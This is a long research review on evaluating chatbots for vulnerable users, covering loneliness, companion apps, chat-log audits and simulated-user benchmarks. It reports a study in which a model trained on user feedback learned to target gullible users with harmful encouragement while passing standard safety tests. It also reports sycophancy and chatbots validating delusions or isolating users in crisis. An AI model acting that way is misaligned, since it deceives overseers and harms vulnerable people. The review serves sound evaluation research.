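A small study by Aaron Lim and colleagues (2022) was better designed to show which came first, relationship trouble or vulnerability to financial exploitation. Its 26 participants, all aged 50 or over, answered questions about both every two weeks for six months. When someone's relationships were worse than usual for them, their vulnerability score was higher two weeks later, but a higher vulnerability score did not predict worse relationships afterwards. This is weak evidence, because the sample was small and the study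 did not observe any fraud. It suggests that vulnerability can rise and fall in the same person, in which case one loneliness questionnaire at recruitment would miss some of it.

Neither study can separate how often people are targeted from how readily they yield. Lonely people may encounter more scam attempts, because they answer unknown callers and spend longer online. *Exposed to Scams* (2019), a survey by the FINRA Investor Education Foundation, the Better Business Bureau and Stanford researchers, partly addresses this by looking only at people a scammer had contacted. Of about 1,400 people, 47% did not engage, 30% engaged without losing money and 23% lost money. Those who lost money were lonelier and less likely to have discussed the offer with anyone.

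This is the best evidence here that isolation affects yielding as well as exposure. Still, everyone in the survey had reported a scam, some had met more convincing scams than others, and victims described their loneliness after the loss. The finding about discussion fits with Asch's experiments, in which a single dissenter greatly reduced conformity. If the same mechanism is at work here, a tester should ask whether people have someone to consult before they act. Loneliness is an imperfect guide to this, because many lonely people do have someone to consult and some contented people who live alone do not.

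### Who uses companion chatbots

The most detailed study of companion users appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters. The researchers recruited through the panel Prolific and required participants to have used the service for more than a month and talked with at least three characters. About three-quarters were 35 or younger, and only 6.8% were over 50. A subsample of 237 also donated chat histories and chose which conversations to share.

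How many of them were companion users depends on the measure:

| Measure of companionship use | Share |
|---|---|
| Chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots | 11.8% of 1,131 |
| Described their chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "partner" | 51.0% of 1,131 |
| Had at least one companionship-oriented conversation | 92.9% of 237 |

The last figure probably overstates how many people rely on a chatbot for company, because much of the activity on Character.AI is fiction. The researchers found romantic role-play in 68% of the donated sessions and caution that companion-like exchanges can be part of a story. They used a language model to classify the chats, and it may not have reliably distinguished a user's own distress from a character's.

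People with fewer close friends and relatives were more willing to share personal information with chatbots and more likely to give companionship as their main reason for using them. The link with companionship was weak. Network size, age, gender, relationship status and length of use together explained about 3% of the variation in who gave that reason. Single people were slightly less likely than others to give it, so relationship status would be a poor substitute for asking about loneliness.

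Among people with the same overall intensity of chatbot use, those who used chatbots for companionship reported lower well-being. When companionship users were identified by their self-reported main reason for using chatbots, the gap was wider among people who used them intensively or disclosed a lot to them. Three of the six items averaged into the well-being score concerned loneliness, social support and belonging, so a lonely person scores low almost by definition.

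In Stanford's (2026) account of the research, senior researcher Diyi Yang says that in many cases people feel lonelier when they engage with AI. A survey taken at one moment cannot establish this, and the researchers acknowledge in the paper that reverse causation is possible, since lonely people may be more likely to seek out chatbots.

Suppose that chatbots have no effect on loneliness, that 20% of people are lonely, and that 30% of lonely people and 10% of others use a companion chatbot. Out of 100 people, 6 lonely people and 8 others would then be users. Lonely people would make up 43% of users (6 of 14) but only 16% of non-users (14 of 86). A survey would find loneliness far more common among users than non-users, even though chatbots had not caused the difference.

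Reverse causation weakens the claim that chatbots make people lonely, but not the evidence about who encounters them. It therefore matters less to a test designer than to someone deciding whether to ban companion chatbots. In the example, 43% of the people who encounter a companion chatbot are lonely, whatever the reason, so a general sample with 20% lonely people would under-represent them by about half. The survey does not show that lonely users are more susceptible, whichever way the causation runs, because it did not measure whether a chatbot changed anyone's beliefs or actions.

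Follow-up studies have tried to work out the direction. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. How intensively people used chatbots at the start did not directly predict their later well-being. But early heavy users tended to remain heavy users, and heavy users at the second survey spent less time with other people and had lower well-being. That survey measured use, time with people and well-being together, so any of the three could have come first. The indirect associations between early use and later well-being were also tiny, at 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations, and nearly two-thirds of the original participants had dropped out.

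*Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes another year-long study, this one of adults in four English-speaking countries. The study found some evidence that lonely people turned to chatbots more, and that people who did so tended to become lonelier. Because it did not randomly assign people to use chatbots, something else, such as a bereavement or worsening depression, could have increased both loneliness and chatbot use.

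### Attachment, dependence and addiction

Some researchers describe heavy users of AI companions as attached or addicted. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review by Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues that examines whether the evidence supports those labels. In attachment theory, a person who is attached wants to stay close to someone, turns to them in distress, uses them as a secure base for exploring the world and suffers when separated. Addiction requires loss of control, neglect of other parts of life, or continued use despite harm. The reviewers examined 12 studies of robots and chatbots and concluded that people formed bonds that mattered to them, but that the studies did not prove true attachment or a distinct addiction.

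The records of the review's original literature search had not survived, so the team reconstructed the set of studies afterwards and does not call it exhaustive. The review concludes that researchers have not demonstrated attachment or addiction, but this does not show that they don't occur. In one of the 12 studies, a survey of student users of the companion app Replika, 90% reported loneliness and 90% felt at least moderate support from the chatbot. Figures like these show that lonely people use and value companions, but not that they have lost control of their use.

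Manipulation may work even on users who are not clinically attached to a chatbot. Someone who just enjoys its company might still pay for another month when it pleads with her to stay. Testers would do better to ask people about specific behaviour, such as whether they have tried to cut down or have cancelled plans with friends, than to recruit those who score as addicted on a questionnaire.

### Chat logs and company records

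Chat logs show what people and chatbots actually wrote, which self-reports can't. *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes an analysis by Jared Moore and colleagues of the logs of 19 people who said that chatbots, mainly ChatGPT, had harmed them psychologically. The logs held 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. More than 70% of the chatbots' replies were sycophantic, meaning they flattered the user or agreed too readily.

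The researchers selected people because they had been harmed and had no comparison group, so the logs can't be used to estimate how common such harm is or to identify which traits lead to it. If chatbots are sycophantic in 70% of replies to everyone, sycophancy alone doesn't explain why these 19 people developed delusions and millions of others did not. The logs are still useful for planning a test because they contain about 20,000 messages per person and 80 per conversation, whereas Akbulut and colleagues' participants needed to exchange only five messages each way with Gemini.

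Companies can search the records of all their users, including those who never complain. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic used a language model to assess about 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week. They looked for signs of disempowerment, meaning that a conversation could leave someone with a distorted view of reality, with values that are not their own, or acting against their own values. The potential for distorting someone's view of reality was severe in about one conversation in 1,300, compared with about one in 2,100 for values and one in 6,000 for actions.

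The team also looked for circumstances that might make matters worse. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example because of a crisis, and these conversations had more disempowerment potential. This association may be partly an artefact, because a language model judged vulnerability and disempowerment potential from the same text, and an emotional conversation could raise both scores. The researchers mostly measured potential for harm because they could not see what users later believed or did. Users also rated the potentially disempowering conversations higher than average, so complaints and low ratings would be a poor way to find the people affected.

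OpenAI counted users instead of conversations, and estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% show explicit signs of planning or intending suicide, and 0.15% show heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so the first group would be about 560,000 people and the other two about 1.2 million each. These estimates cannot show whether ChatGPT caused any of these states. OpenAI also warned that such conversations are so rare that small differences in how it measures them could change the figures considerably.

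A weekly share also doesn't measure how many people are affected over a year. The yearly share would be about 0.15% if the same people showed heightened attachment every week, but close to 8% if different people did each week. In the first case, testers would need to find particular individuals from a small, lasting group. In the second, many ordinary users would pass through a vulnerable period, and testers would need to recruit them during it.

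### How common these groups are

The next table shows how many people a tester would have to screen to find 200 members of each group, assuming the screening made no errors. The figure for loneliness is a 2025 estimate by the World Health Organization.

| Group | Share | Screened to find 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Mild cognitive impairment | 22% of Americans aged 65 and over | 900 |
| Lonely | about 17% of people worldwide | 1,200 |
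| Companionship as main reason for use | 11.8% of surveyed Character.AI users | 1,700 |
| Dementia | 10% of Americans aged 65 and over | 2,000 |
| Heightened attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% of weekly users | 133,000 |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% of weekly users | 286,000 |

An ordinary online panel could supply enough lonely people, but a general sample of 1,000 ChatGPT users would contain one or two people with heightened attachment and probably nobody with signs of psychosis. Only the company that holds the records could realistically find more people in either group.

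The more common groups are easier to recruit, but their labels cover very different people. "Over 60" includes both a working accountant of 61 and a widow of 88 with failing memory, and the phishing studies give more reason to worry about the widow. "Lonely" doesn't distinguish people who have someone to consult from people who don't. It also doesn't mainly describe older people, since the World Health Organization finds loneliness more common among teenagers and young adults. "Heavy user" is also too broad, since *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* points out that the same amount of use can reflect casual enjoyment in one person and dependence in another. In the Character.AI survey, people who used chatbots more intensively reported higher well-being, and only those who wanted companionship from them reported lower well-being.

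## Tests that use simulated vulnerable users

Simulated users can stand in for groups that are too rare to recruit from a panel, and several research teams now test chatbots with simulated users who appear suicidal, delusional or dependent. The transcripts show how a system treats someone who appears vulnerable, but not whether a real person in the same position would give in to the system's influence.

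### How such a test runs

Researchers write personas for one language model to play. That model talks with the chatbot under test for many turns, and another model scores the transcript. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) proposed a test of this kind for the mental health company Spring Health. It checks how chatbots respond to people at risk of suicide.

Clinicians wrote VERA-MH's first ten personas, giving each a level of suicide risk, demographic details and a way of communicating. They left out young people to keep the first version simple. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) instead started from 40 news reports, court filings, clinical case reports and other sources about real people whose delusions grew while they used chatbots. Claude Opus 4.6 then recombined details from these cases into 30 fictional people aged 17 to 68.

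Each of these personas has a background, vulnerabilities, a recent problem, a delusional belief, sample messages and symptoms that get worse during the conversation. One is a 22-year-old barista in Portland who has just been through a breakup and believes she is in a relationship with the chatbot. Early on she stops eating proper meals, saying she doesn't need food because the AI fills her up emotionally.

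By 2026, *VERA-MH* had 100 personas. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) gave 30 of them a high risk of suicide, 30 a medium risk, 30 a low risk and 10 none, and assigned their other traits at random. Socially isolated personas are therefore not systematically older or poorer than the rest, so a tester could separate the effect of isolation from the effects of age and money. Random assignment can also produce unlikely combinations of traits, so clinicians checked the final list. The personas have no assigned race, and the model playing them is not given their names, because it might act out a stereotype.

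The model that plays the user also needs instructions on style. VERA-MH's early simulated users wrote several grammatical paragraphs at a time, thanked the chatbot profusely and described their states of mind between asterisks. The current ones write less and end the conversation when they no longer expect useful information. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) has its simulator plan each message in advance, reveal the user's situation gradually and vary the typing.

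The conversation has to last many turns because people may mention suicidal thoughts late or only in passing. A judge model then scores the chatbot against a rubric. VERA-MH's judge answers up to 35 questions, most of them yes-or-no, about whether the chatbot did something harmful or omitted something important. Developers can therefore see which behaviour lowered the rating.

A simulated user's persona can contain traits that never come out in conversation. If the user never mentions being lonely, the test cannot show how the chatbot treats lonely people. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) therefore tells its judge to consider only what the user revealed, and it audits the simulated user separately from the chatbot. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) asked clinicians how openly VERA-MH's simulated users had disclosed their distress. The clinicians'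 answers matched the simulated users' instructions in only 36.5% of ratings.

### A model that learned to target gullible users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) give the clearest reason for including vulnerable users in a test. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, to please simulated users. In one set of conversations, a user told a chatbot therapist about a problem such as gambling, drinking or theft, and the chatbot replied once. Another copy of Llama rated the reply from 1 to 10, as the user might. They counted the top sixteenth of replies as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the chatbot to write more like the first and less like the second, and repeated the cycle.

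The simulated users were either gullible or independent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote their backgrounds, which the chatbot could read as if they were stored in its memory. The background had to imply that a gullible patient was easily convinced and either gullible or too dependent on the therapist, and that an independent patient made their own decisions. Gullible users gave high ratings to replies that encouraged the harmful habit, while independent users preferred sound advice.

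Even when only 2% of users were gullible, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their described traits. It encouraged their harmful habits and behaved well with nearly everyone else. When a pharmacist with a gambling problem planned to take medication from work and sell it, one trained model told her the plan was clever.

A tester who drew 30 users at random from this population would have a 55% chance of including no gullible users (0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55). Standard safety tests did not detect the behaviour either. Williams and colleagues used a test of toxic language and two tests of sycophancy, one of which checks whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question to match the user's guess. The model trained with 2% gullible users scored about the same as it had before training. Nothing in those tests resembles a gullible person asking for help with an addiction, so they would not trigger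 the behaviour. Adding ordinary safety data during training improved the scores on these tests but did little to reduce the harm.

It might seem that the word "gullible" gave the game away, so the researchers tried other cues, this time with equal numbers of both kinds of user:

- With no stored background and only faint hints in the opening message, the model struggled to tell users apart after one message but managed it after two.
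- With identical opening messages, it had to learn from the conversation itself. Harmful replies appeared in 75% of conversations with gullible users and 20% of those with independent users.
- When the only difference was that gullible users liked red and independent users liked blue, the model learned faster than it had from descriptions of character.

The favourite-colour result complicates the design of stress tests. Testers would choose personas who are lonely, old or credulous, but a model could learn to target people by another trait that correlates with generous feedback. Testers can catch this only if they know what the model learned from or vary many seemingly irrelevant traits. However, these variants of the experiment don't show that a model could pick up such faint cues when only 2% of users are gullible.

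Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of their set-up are unrealistic. In one set of conversations, the chatbot's booking tool always fails. In another, users who follow harmful advice always have a good experience and so give higher ratings. Williams and colleagues argue that their conclusion requires only a small minority of real users who reward harmful replies. That seems plausible, given Sharma and colleagues' finding that people rated potentially disempowering conversations with Claude above average. But the experiment only shows what a model can learn if such users exist and a company trains directly on their feedback. It doesn't measure how often commercial chatbots have learned the same behavior.

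### Worse treatment, or the same treatment with worse results

Later work has tested chatbots that people actually use, with longer conversations and personas that clinicians wrote or reviewed. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) introduced SIM-VAIL, which combines five psychiatric vulnerabilities with six intents. The vulnerabilities are depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and insecure attachment. The intents include getting a belief confirmed, getting permission for something risky and becoming close to the chatbot. The researchers ran each of the 30 combinations three times with each of nine chatbots, producing 810 conversations of up to ten turns.

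A judge model scored how concerning each chatbot's behaviour was, from 1 to 10. Scores were highest for users with psychosis or mania and lowest for those with OCD. They also depended on how a user's condition combined with their intentions. For example, users with OCD generally got safe replies, except when they wanted to depend on the chatbot or planned something risky. Replies became more concerning as conversations went on, with the steepest increase for mania and psychosis. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average score (1.02) and Grok 4 the highest.

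Claude Sonnet 4.5 also played the simulated users, and the related model Claude Opus 4.5 was the judge. To check for favouritism, the researchers audited Claude Sonnet 4.5 again with GPT-5 in both roles, and Sonnet's score rose to 1.9. They compared this with the next-best score in the original audit, GPT-5's 3.02. A fairer check would re-audit the other chatbots with GPT-5 as well, since GPT-5 might test or judge all of them more leniently.

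Weilnhammer and colleagues also simulated a psychologically healthy adult with the same six intents, and the chatbots scored significantly better. That gap could appear even if the chatbots treated vulnerable users no differently. If a chatbot cheers on everyone's plans, the judge will rate this as harmless when the user wants to start a book club and alarming when a manic user wants to spend his savings on an invention. Such a chatbot would hurt only some users while treating everyone the same, unlike the one in Williams and colleagues' experiment, which singled people out. Testing with a general sample could reveal the indiscriminate cheering but not the targeting. To tell the two apart, a tester could send identical messages from users whose stored backgrounds differ.

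Aquilina and colleagues came closer to a controlled comparison by running each persona in two versions. In both, the user's distress worsened over 16 turns and ended in thoughts of self-harm, suicide or harming others, but the user expressed that distress through a delusion in only one version. They tested six models in 4,200 conversations and used some of these to test ways of prompting the chatbot to respond more safely.

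The judge found that Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 endorsed the delusion in fewer than 5% of their replies to delusional users. The rate was 41% for Llama-3.3-70B and between 53% and 61% for three smaller open models. All six models stayed below 6% with users who were only distressed, as expected, since those users had no delusion to endorse.

Whether a chatbot pointed the user towards help is a more informative measure, because both versions of the user needed help. In the final, most dangerous phase, OLMo-3-7B suggested professional or social support at least once in 66% of conversations with distressed users but only 22% of those with delusional users. For Qwen3-30B, the figures were 37% and 11%. The stronger models, by contrast, intervened more often when the user was delusional.

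The weaker models detected the distress. When told to assess the user before replying, they reported moderate distress in at least 88% of the final turns in both versions. Telling a model to assess distress first therefore did little for delusional users. It worked better to have the model look for delusions and plan its response accordingly, although some models were poor at spotting them.

Which vulnerabilities a test simulates matters as much as whether it includes vulnerable users. OLMo-3-7B offered help to distressed personas three times as often as to delusional ones, so a test that used only distressed personas would have missed this difference. *SimAI* (2026), which builds its vulnerable users from psychological network models, also found that chatbots uncritically validated delusions.

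### Companion apps and users in crisis

Most of these audits test the model through a developer interface, without the instructions, filters and memory that a company adds to its product. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tests the public products. Its test, MIRROR-Eval, comes from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and the research organisation FAR.AI. It has six personas: a teenage boy, a teenage girl, a young man, a young woman, a middle-aged man and an elderly widow. Each appears at two stages of a suicidal crisis, first with thoughts of suicide and then with an explicit plan.

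The researchers ran 960 conversations of 20 turns and had GPT-5.4 mark each chatbot reply for nine harmful behaviours, such as validating harmful beliefs or drawing the user away from other people. The table shows how many conversations contained at least five such marks:

| Product | Conversations with five or more harmful marks |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" character | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" character | 86.7% |
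| Character.AI, "Best Friend" character | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

Recognising the crisis was not enough to prevent harm. Grok 4.3 responded as though it had recognised the danger in 85% of conversations, yet most of its conversations still passed the five-mark threshold. When the user moved from thoughts to a plan, the share of conversations above the threshold fell from 23% to 10% for GPT-5.5 but rose from 65% to 100% for Grok. Replika's average rose from 6 harmful marks per conversation to 18. Liao and colleagues caution that the increases may reflect the judge reacting more strongly to explicit plans, though that would not explain why GPT-5.5 improved.

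Experiments on people provide almost no evidence about minors, so the teenage personas are useful. When these personas expressed suicidal thoughts, companion apps averaged 10.6 harmful marks per conversation and general-purpose chatbots averaged 4.2. This is evidence of how the products treat a user who appears to be a teenager, but not of how a teenager would respond.

The kind of harm also varied between personas. Reserved male personas received more shaming replies, and replies to the bereaved widow more often drew her away from other people. The highest average, 33.4 marks per conversation, came from pairing the widow at the planning stage with the Bully Cheerleader. But there is only one widow, and she differs from the teenage boy in age, sex, bereavement and other traits, so we can't tell which trait made the difference. VERA-MH would suit that question better because it assigns traits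 randomly.

VERA-MH mostly detects neglect, which can be deadly but isn't manipulation. Bentley and colleagues applied it to 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In half of them, the judge gave the worst rating because the chatbot never established whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was in danger. A chatbot shared information about possible suicide methods in only two conversations. A good VERA-MH result therefore doesn't show that a chatbot avoids manipulating people. SIM-VAIL comes closer to measuring a propensity to manipulate, because its judge also scores sycophancy and emotionally manipulative language.

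### Whether people agree with the judge

All these results depend on a language model's reading of the transcripts, and the research teams checked it in different ways:

| Test | Who checked | Agreement between people | Agreement between people and the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIM-VAIL | 27 doctors | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Lost in Delusion (safety scores) | 5 trained annotators | 0.77 to 0.88 | 0.72 to 0.82 |
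| VERA-MH | 6 clinicians | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| MIRROR-Eval | 6 experts, who rated the definitions only | – | – |

The SIM-VAIL figures are correlations and the next two rows use Krippendorff's alpha, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

SIM-VAIL's judge agreed with the doctors slightly better than the doctors agreed with one another. Weilnhammer and colleagues take this as support for the judge, but it also shows how little the doctors agreed. Of the 27 doctors, 17 did not give a specialty, and none of the other ten was a psychiatrist. The judge agreed better with one of the study's own psychiatrists, who scored a third of the conversations in full. Microsoft, which makes a competing chatbot, paid for the doctors' ratings and employs one of the lead researchers. None of the nine chatbots tested was Microsoft's.

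VERA-MH's clinicians agreed more, perhaps because they trained together on the rubric and all worked for Spring Health. The training seems to have been needed, since the ratings of 15 clinicians in an earlier trial were inconsistent. The judge in that trial was also more lenient than the clinicians. Even the improved version missed some serious failures. When the clinicians' consensus was the worst rating, the judge gave a better one in 15% to 23% of cases, depending on which model was used.

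Two of the five annotators for *Lost in Delusion* were its own authors, and the other three were graduate students in computer science. Two raters with training in clinical psychology separately checked the simulated users' messages. They agreed well with the intended level of distress (0.81, on a similar scale) and less well on whether a message was delusional (0.57).

MIRROR-Eval has the weakest check. Mental health practitioners reviewed its personas, and the six experts approved most of the rubric's definitions. But approving a definition doesn't show that GPT-5.4 applied it correctly to 960 conversations. The gap between Replika and Claude Sonnet 5 is too wide for ordinary scoring errors to explain. The smaller differences, including those between personas, are less certain.

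### Yielding is part of the script

Clinicians can confirm that a chatbot's reply was dangerous, but a simulated user's decline is not evidence of the chatbot's influence when the decline is scripted. Aquilina and colleagues told their simulated users to greet any validation of their beliefs "with excitement, fascination, or deepening conviction" and never to push back on what the chatbot said about itself. The instructions also set the turn at which distress would worsen, so the barista gets worse on schedule whether the chatbot's replies are reckless or kind. This design is sensible if the aim is to put every chatbot through the same crisis.

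Most of these audits test how users influence the chatbot rather than how the chatbot influences users. SIM-VAIL instructs its simulated users to draw the chatbot into a safety failure, so it measures how readily the chatbot goes along with a vulnerable person. When the researchers replaced a user's message with a calmer one, the chatbot's next reply became less concerning. Akbulut and colleagues, by contrast, gave the chatbot a goal and measured whether it influenced people.

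A chatbot may resist a user's delusions and still use guilt to keep a lonely person from leaving the conversation. Testing for this would require a simulated user who tries to say goodbye. VERA-MH's simulated users can already end a conversation, and many do so in apparent frustration, but its rubric concerns suicide risk.

Williams and colleagues made a simulated user's behaviour depend on the chatbot's advice. In one set of conversations, the user wondered whether to try something risky, such as smoking or online gambling. GPT-4o-mini then estimated the probability that the user would go ahead, and the program used that probability to randomly select the outcome. After training, the chatbot left out the drawbacks, and simulated users took the harmful action much more often. The transcripts show the change in the chatbot's advice, but the rise in harmful actions is GPT-4o-mini's prediction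 of what people would do.

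## Whether simulated users respond as people do

Researchers can check predictions like GPT-4o-mini's by running the same study on people and on simulated users. A simulation might reproduce the average response of a population, the differences between groups, the answers of a particular person, or the way a conversation develops. A simulation that reproduces one of these may not reproduce the others. For example, it can match the average exactly without identifying who is susceptible. A stress test depends mainly on differences between groups, but simulations have done best on averages.

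### Average effects

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes two large projects in which language models predicted the results of experiments on people. One covered 156 experiments in psychology and management, and the other covered 70 survey experiments. Predicted and actual effect sizes correlated at roughly 0.85 in one project and 0.5 in the other. Even at the lower correlation, a developer with 20 candidate messages could use such predictions to drop the least promising ones before recruiting anyone.

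However, the models overestimated the effects on average and often predicted effects that the human studies had not found. In the project with 156 experiments, models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects but also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. Suppose a tester simulates 100 possible effects of manipulation, of which 20 are real. At those rates, about 16 of the real effects and 66 of the other 80 would come out significant, so a significant result would be almost no evidence that an effect was real. This is close to a worst case, because both rates are maximums across models and some of the human studies probably missed real effects.

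Simulated users also reproduced people's average preferences in Kirk, Leqi and colleagues' *PRISM-X* (2026). 530 people from 52 countries talked with four chatbots side by side and ranked them by preference. GPT-4o then played a simulated twin of each participant, based on their demographics and their own description of their values. When the twins held their own conversations, their overall ranking of the chatbots matched the human ranking, and the estimated strength of preference for each chatbot correlated at 0.98 with the human estimate. When the twins instead read the participants' real conversations, the correlation was 0.99, but the top two chatbots swapped places. A high correlation is fairly easy to get with only four chatbots, and liking a chatbot is different from being influenced by it. Still, a developer could have used the simulation to learn which of these chatbots people preferred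 without recruiting anyone.

### Differences between groups

A model can simulate differences in susceptibility only if it gives each trait roughly the influence it has in real people. *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (Choi, Young and Ferrara, 2026) tested this with three surveys, two from the United States and one from South Korea. The 1,571 respondents rated how much they believed false claims about health, climate change or pandemic politics, and how willing they were to share them. One claim was that vaccinated people emit Bluetooth signals. A range of language models answered the same questions in each respondent's place, using information about that person's demographics, attitudes, media habits and social network.

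They then measured how well these profiles predicted the answers:

| | People | Simulated respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in belief explained by the profile: health | 7% | 83% |
| Variation in belief explained by the profile: climate | 10% | 76% |
| Variation in belief explained by the profile: politics | 23% | 74% |
| Correlation between believing and sharing: health | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| Correlation between believing and sharing: climate | 0.42 | 0.96 |
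| Correlation between believing and sharing: politics | 0.34 | 0.75 |

Simulated people with similar profiles disagree much less often than real people with similar profiles do, so a simulation would greatly overstate how well a screening questionnaire identifies susceptible people. Explaining 7% of the variation corresponds to a correlation of about 0.26, close to the 0.25 between the persuasion questionnaire and the believability of scams. As in the earlier example, about 5% of the top-scoring tenth would then be highly susceptible. At the simulated correlation of 0.91, about 19% would be. A tester who relied on the simulation would therefore expect to recruit nearly four times as many highly susceptible people as they actually would.

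The models also gave too little weight to social networks. Attitudes and social networks both helped predict people's answers, but in the simulated data attitudes such as trust in science dominated, and leaving out the social network made little or no difference. This is a serious weakness for studying isolation. In the survey of people whom scammers had contacted, those who lost money were less likely to have discussed the offer with anyone. If the same bias affects conversations with chatbots, a simulated widow with nobody to consult may respond much like one who sees her family every day.

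Personas might work better if they described beliefs in more detail. In *BELIEFSIM*, Borah, Khan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict whether particular Americans would judge a claim to be true. In the larger dataset, 409 people had each judged the same 100 claims. Models given no information about the person were right 88.9% of the time. Giving them only the person's demographics made them less accurate. Adding the typical beliefs of the person's demographic group, taken from the World Values Survey, to the demographics raised accuracy to 90.9%. In a smaller dataset of rumours, the same combination raised accuracy from 56.8% to 65.6%.

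The best result, 92.4%, came from a model trained first to predict each group's survey answers and then to predict judgments of claims, and tested on people from a separate study. Much of that accuracy probably comes from predicting which claims people in general find believable, since prompted models without this training reached nearly 89% on the earlier data with no information about the respondent. Adding information about the person raised their accuracy on that data by only two percentage points, even with whichever category of beliefs worked best.

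Borah and colleagues also checked for stereotyping. They selected claims that different demographic groups had judged alike, then swapped one detail in the persona, such as male for female. Several models changed their predictions, especially when the swap involved education or living in a city. A tester using these models would find false differences between groups. The two-stage training almost eliminated the problem.

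Simulated users can also represent some groups better than others even when the persona mentions no group. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria play customers of an online shop. An AI agent, GPT-4o, helped them with tasks such as returning an order. The agent completed 50.6% of tasks for Americans who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% for those who spoke African American Vernacular English. The average gap between simulated and human success rates was 11.7 percentage points for the first group and 20.3 for the second.

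Among participants aged 18 to 34, the gap was 13.0 points for Standard American English speakers, 15.6 for Kenyans, 17.6 for Nigerians, and 18.9 for both Indians and speakers of African American Vernacular English. Each group had only about 40 people, so chance alone would produce a gap of about 7 points, and the order of the countries is uncertain. The difference in success between speakers of the two American dialects grew with age, reaching 19 points among people aged 55 and over, though only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English were that old.

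Seshadri and colleagues compared every group with the same simulated customers, who had no stated dialect or nationality. The study therefore shows the danger of using a generic simulated user. It did not test whether a persona written for a particular group would represent that group better or just caricature it.

### One person's answers

The most favourable evidence on individuals comes from simulations built on a lot of personal detail. Hullman and colleagues describe a study that used in-depth interviews with about 1,000 people to create simulated versions of them. The simulations matched people's survey answers 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. If someone repeats 80% of their answers, the simulation would get 68% right.

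Kirk and colleagues' twins, which had much less information about each participant, did far worse. Twins that read a participant's real conversations picked that person's favourite of the four chatbots 40% of the time, and twins that held their own conversations did so 32% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. People's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time. The twins' overall ranking of the chatbots could still be right because many of their errors about individuals cancelled out.

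The order in which the twins saw the chatbots was part of the problem. Twins that held their own conversations ranked the first chatbot best 45% of the time and the last one only 7% of the time, although the researchers randomised the order. People showed only a slight preference for the last position. A tester could easily mistake this bias for a persona's opinion of the chatbots unless they repeated the test with the order reversed.

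Chen, Chen and Li (2026) studied persuasion directly in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, using ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly acknowledge replies that change their mind. They paired 3,016 successful replies with unsuccessful ones from the same discussions. Eight language models played the original poster and decided whether each reply had changed their view. The models were right between 54% and 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, and GPT-5.5 did best. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.079 to 0.178.

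The models' responses matched one another much more closely than they matched people's. A tester therefore shouldn't be reassured when several simulators give the same answer, because they may all be wrong in the same way.

Small changes in the instructions also had a large effect. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite played the poster, it wrongly reported being persuaded in 38% of all cases and wrongly reported resisting in 8%. When Chen and colleagues asked it to predict the poster's reaction as an outside observer, those figures nearly reversed, to 9% and 38%. The same model can thus overestimate or underestimate persuasion depending on how a tester phrases the question.

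Chen and colleagues found that replies relying on emotion alone persuaded people 42% of the time, but persuaded the models only 24% of the time on average. Only about 60 replies were of this kind, so the size of the difference is uncertain. If the difference holds for chatbots that use guilt or fear, tests with simulated users would underestimate how well those tactics work. The models had no information about the poster's background, so the study doesn't show how well they would have done with a detailed persona. The human labels are also imperfect, because a poster may have been persuaded by a reply without acknowledging it.

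### Beliefs after every message

Most persuasion experiments record opinions only before and after a conversation. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026), participants also gave their opinions during it. The researchers call their system PersuasionTrace. American participants talked with GPT-5, which argued against whichever side they leaned towards and was allowed to lie. Participants rated their agreement with a claim from 0 to 100 after each of GPT-5's messages, and most conversations lasted four turns.

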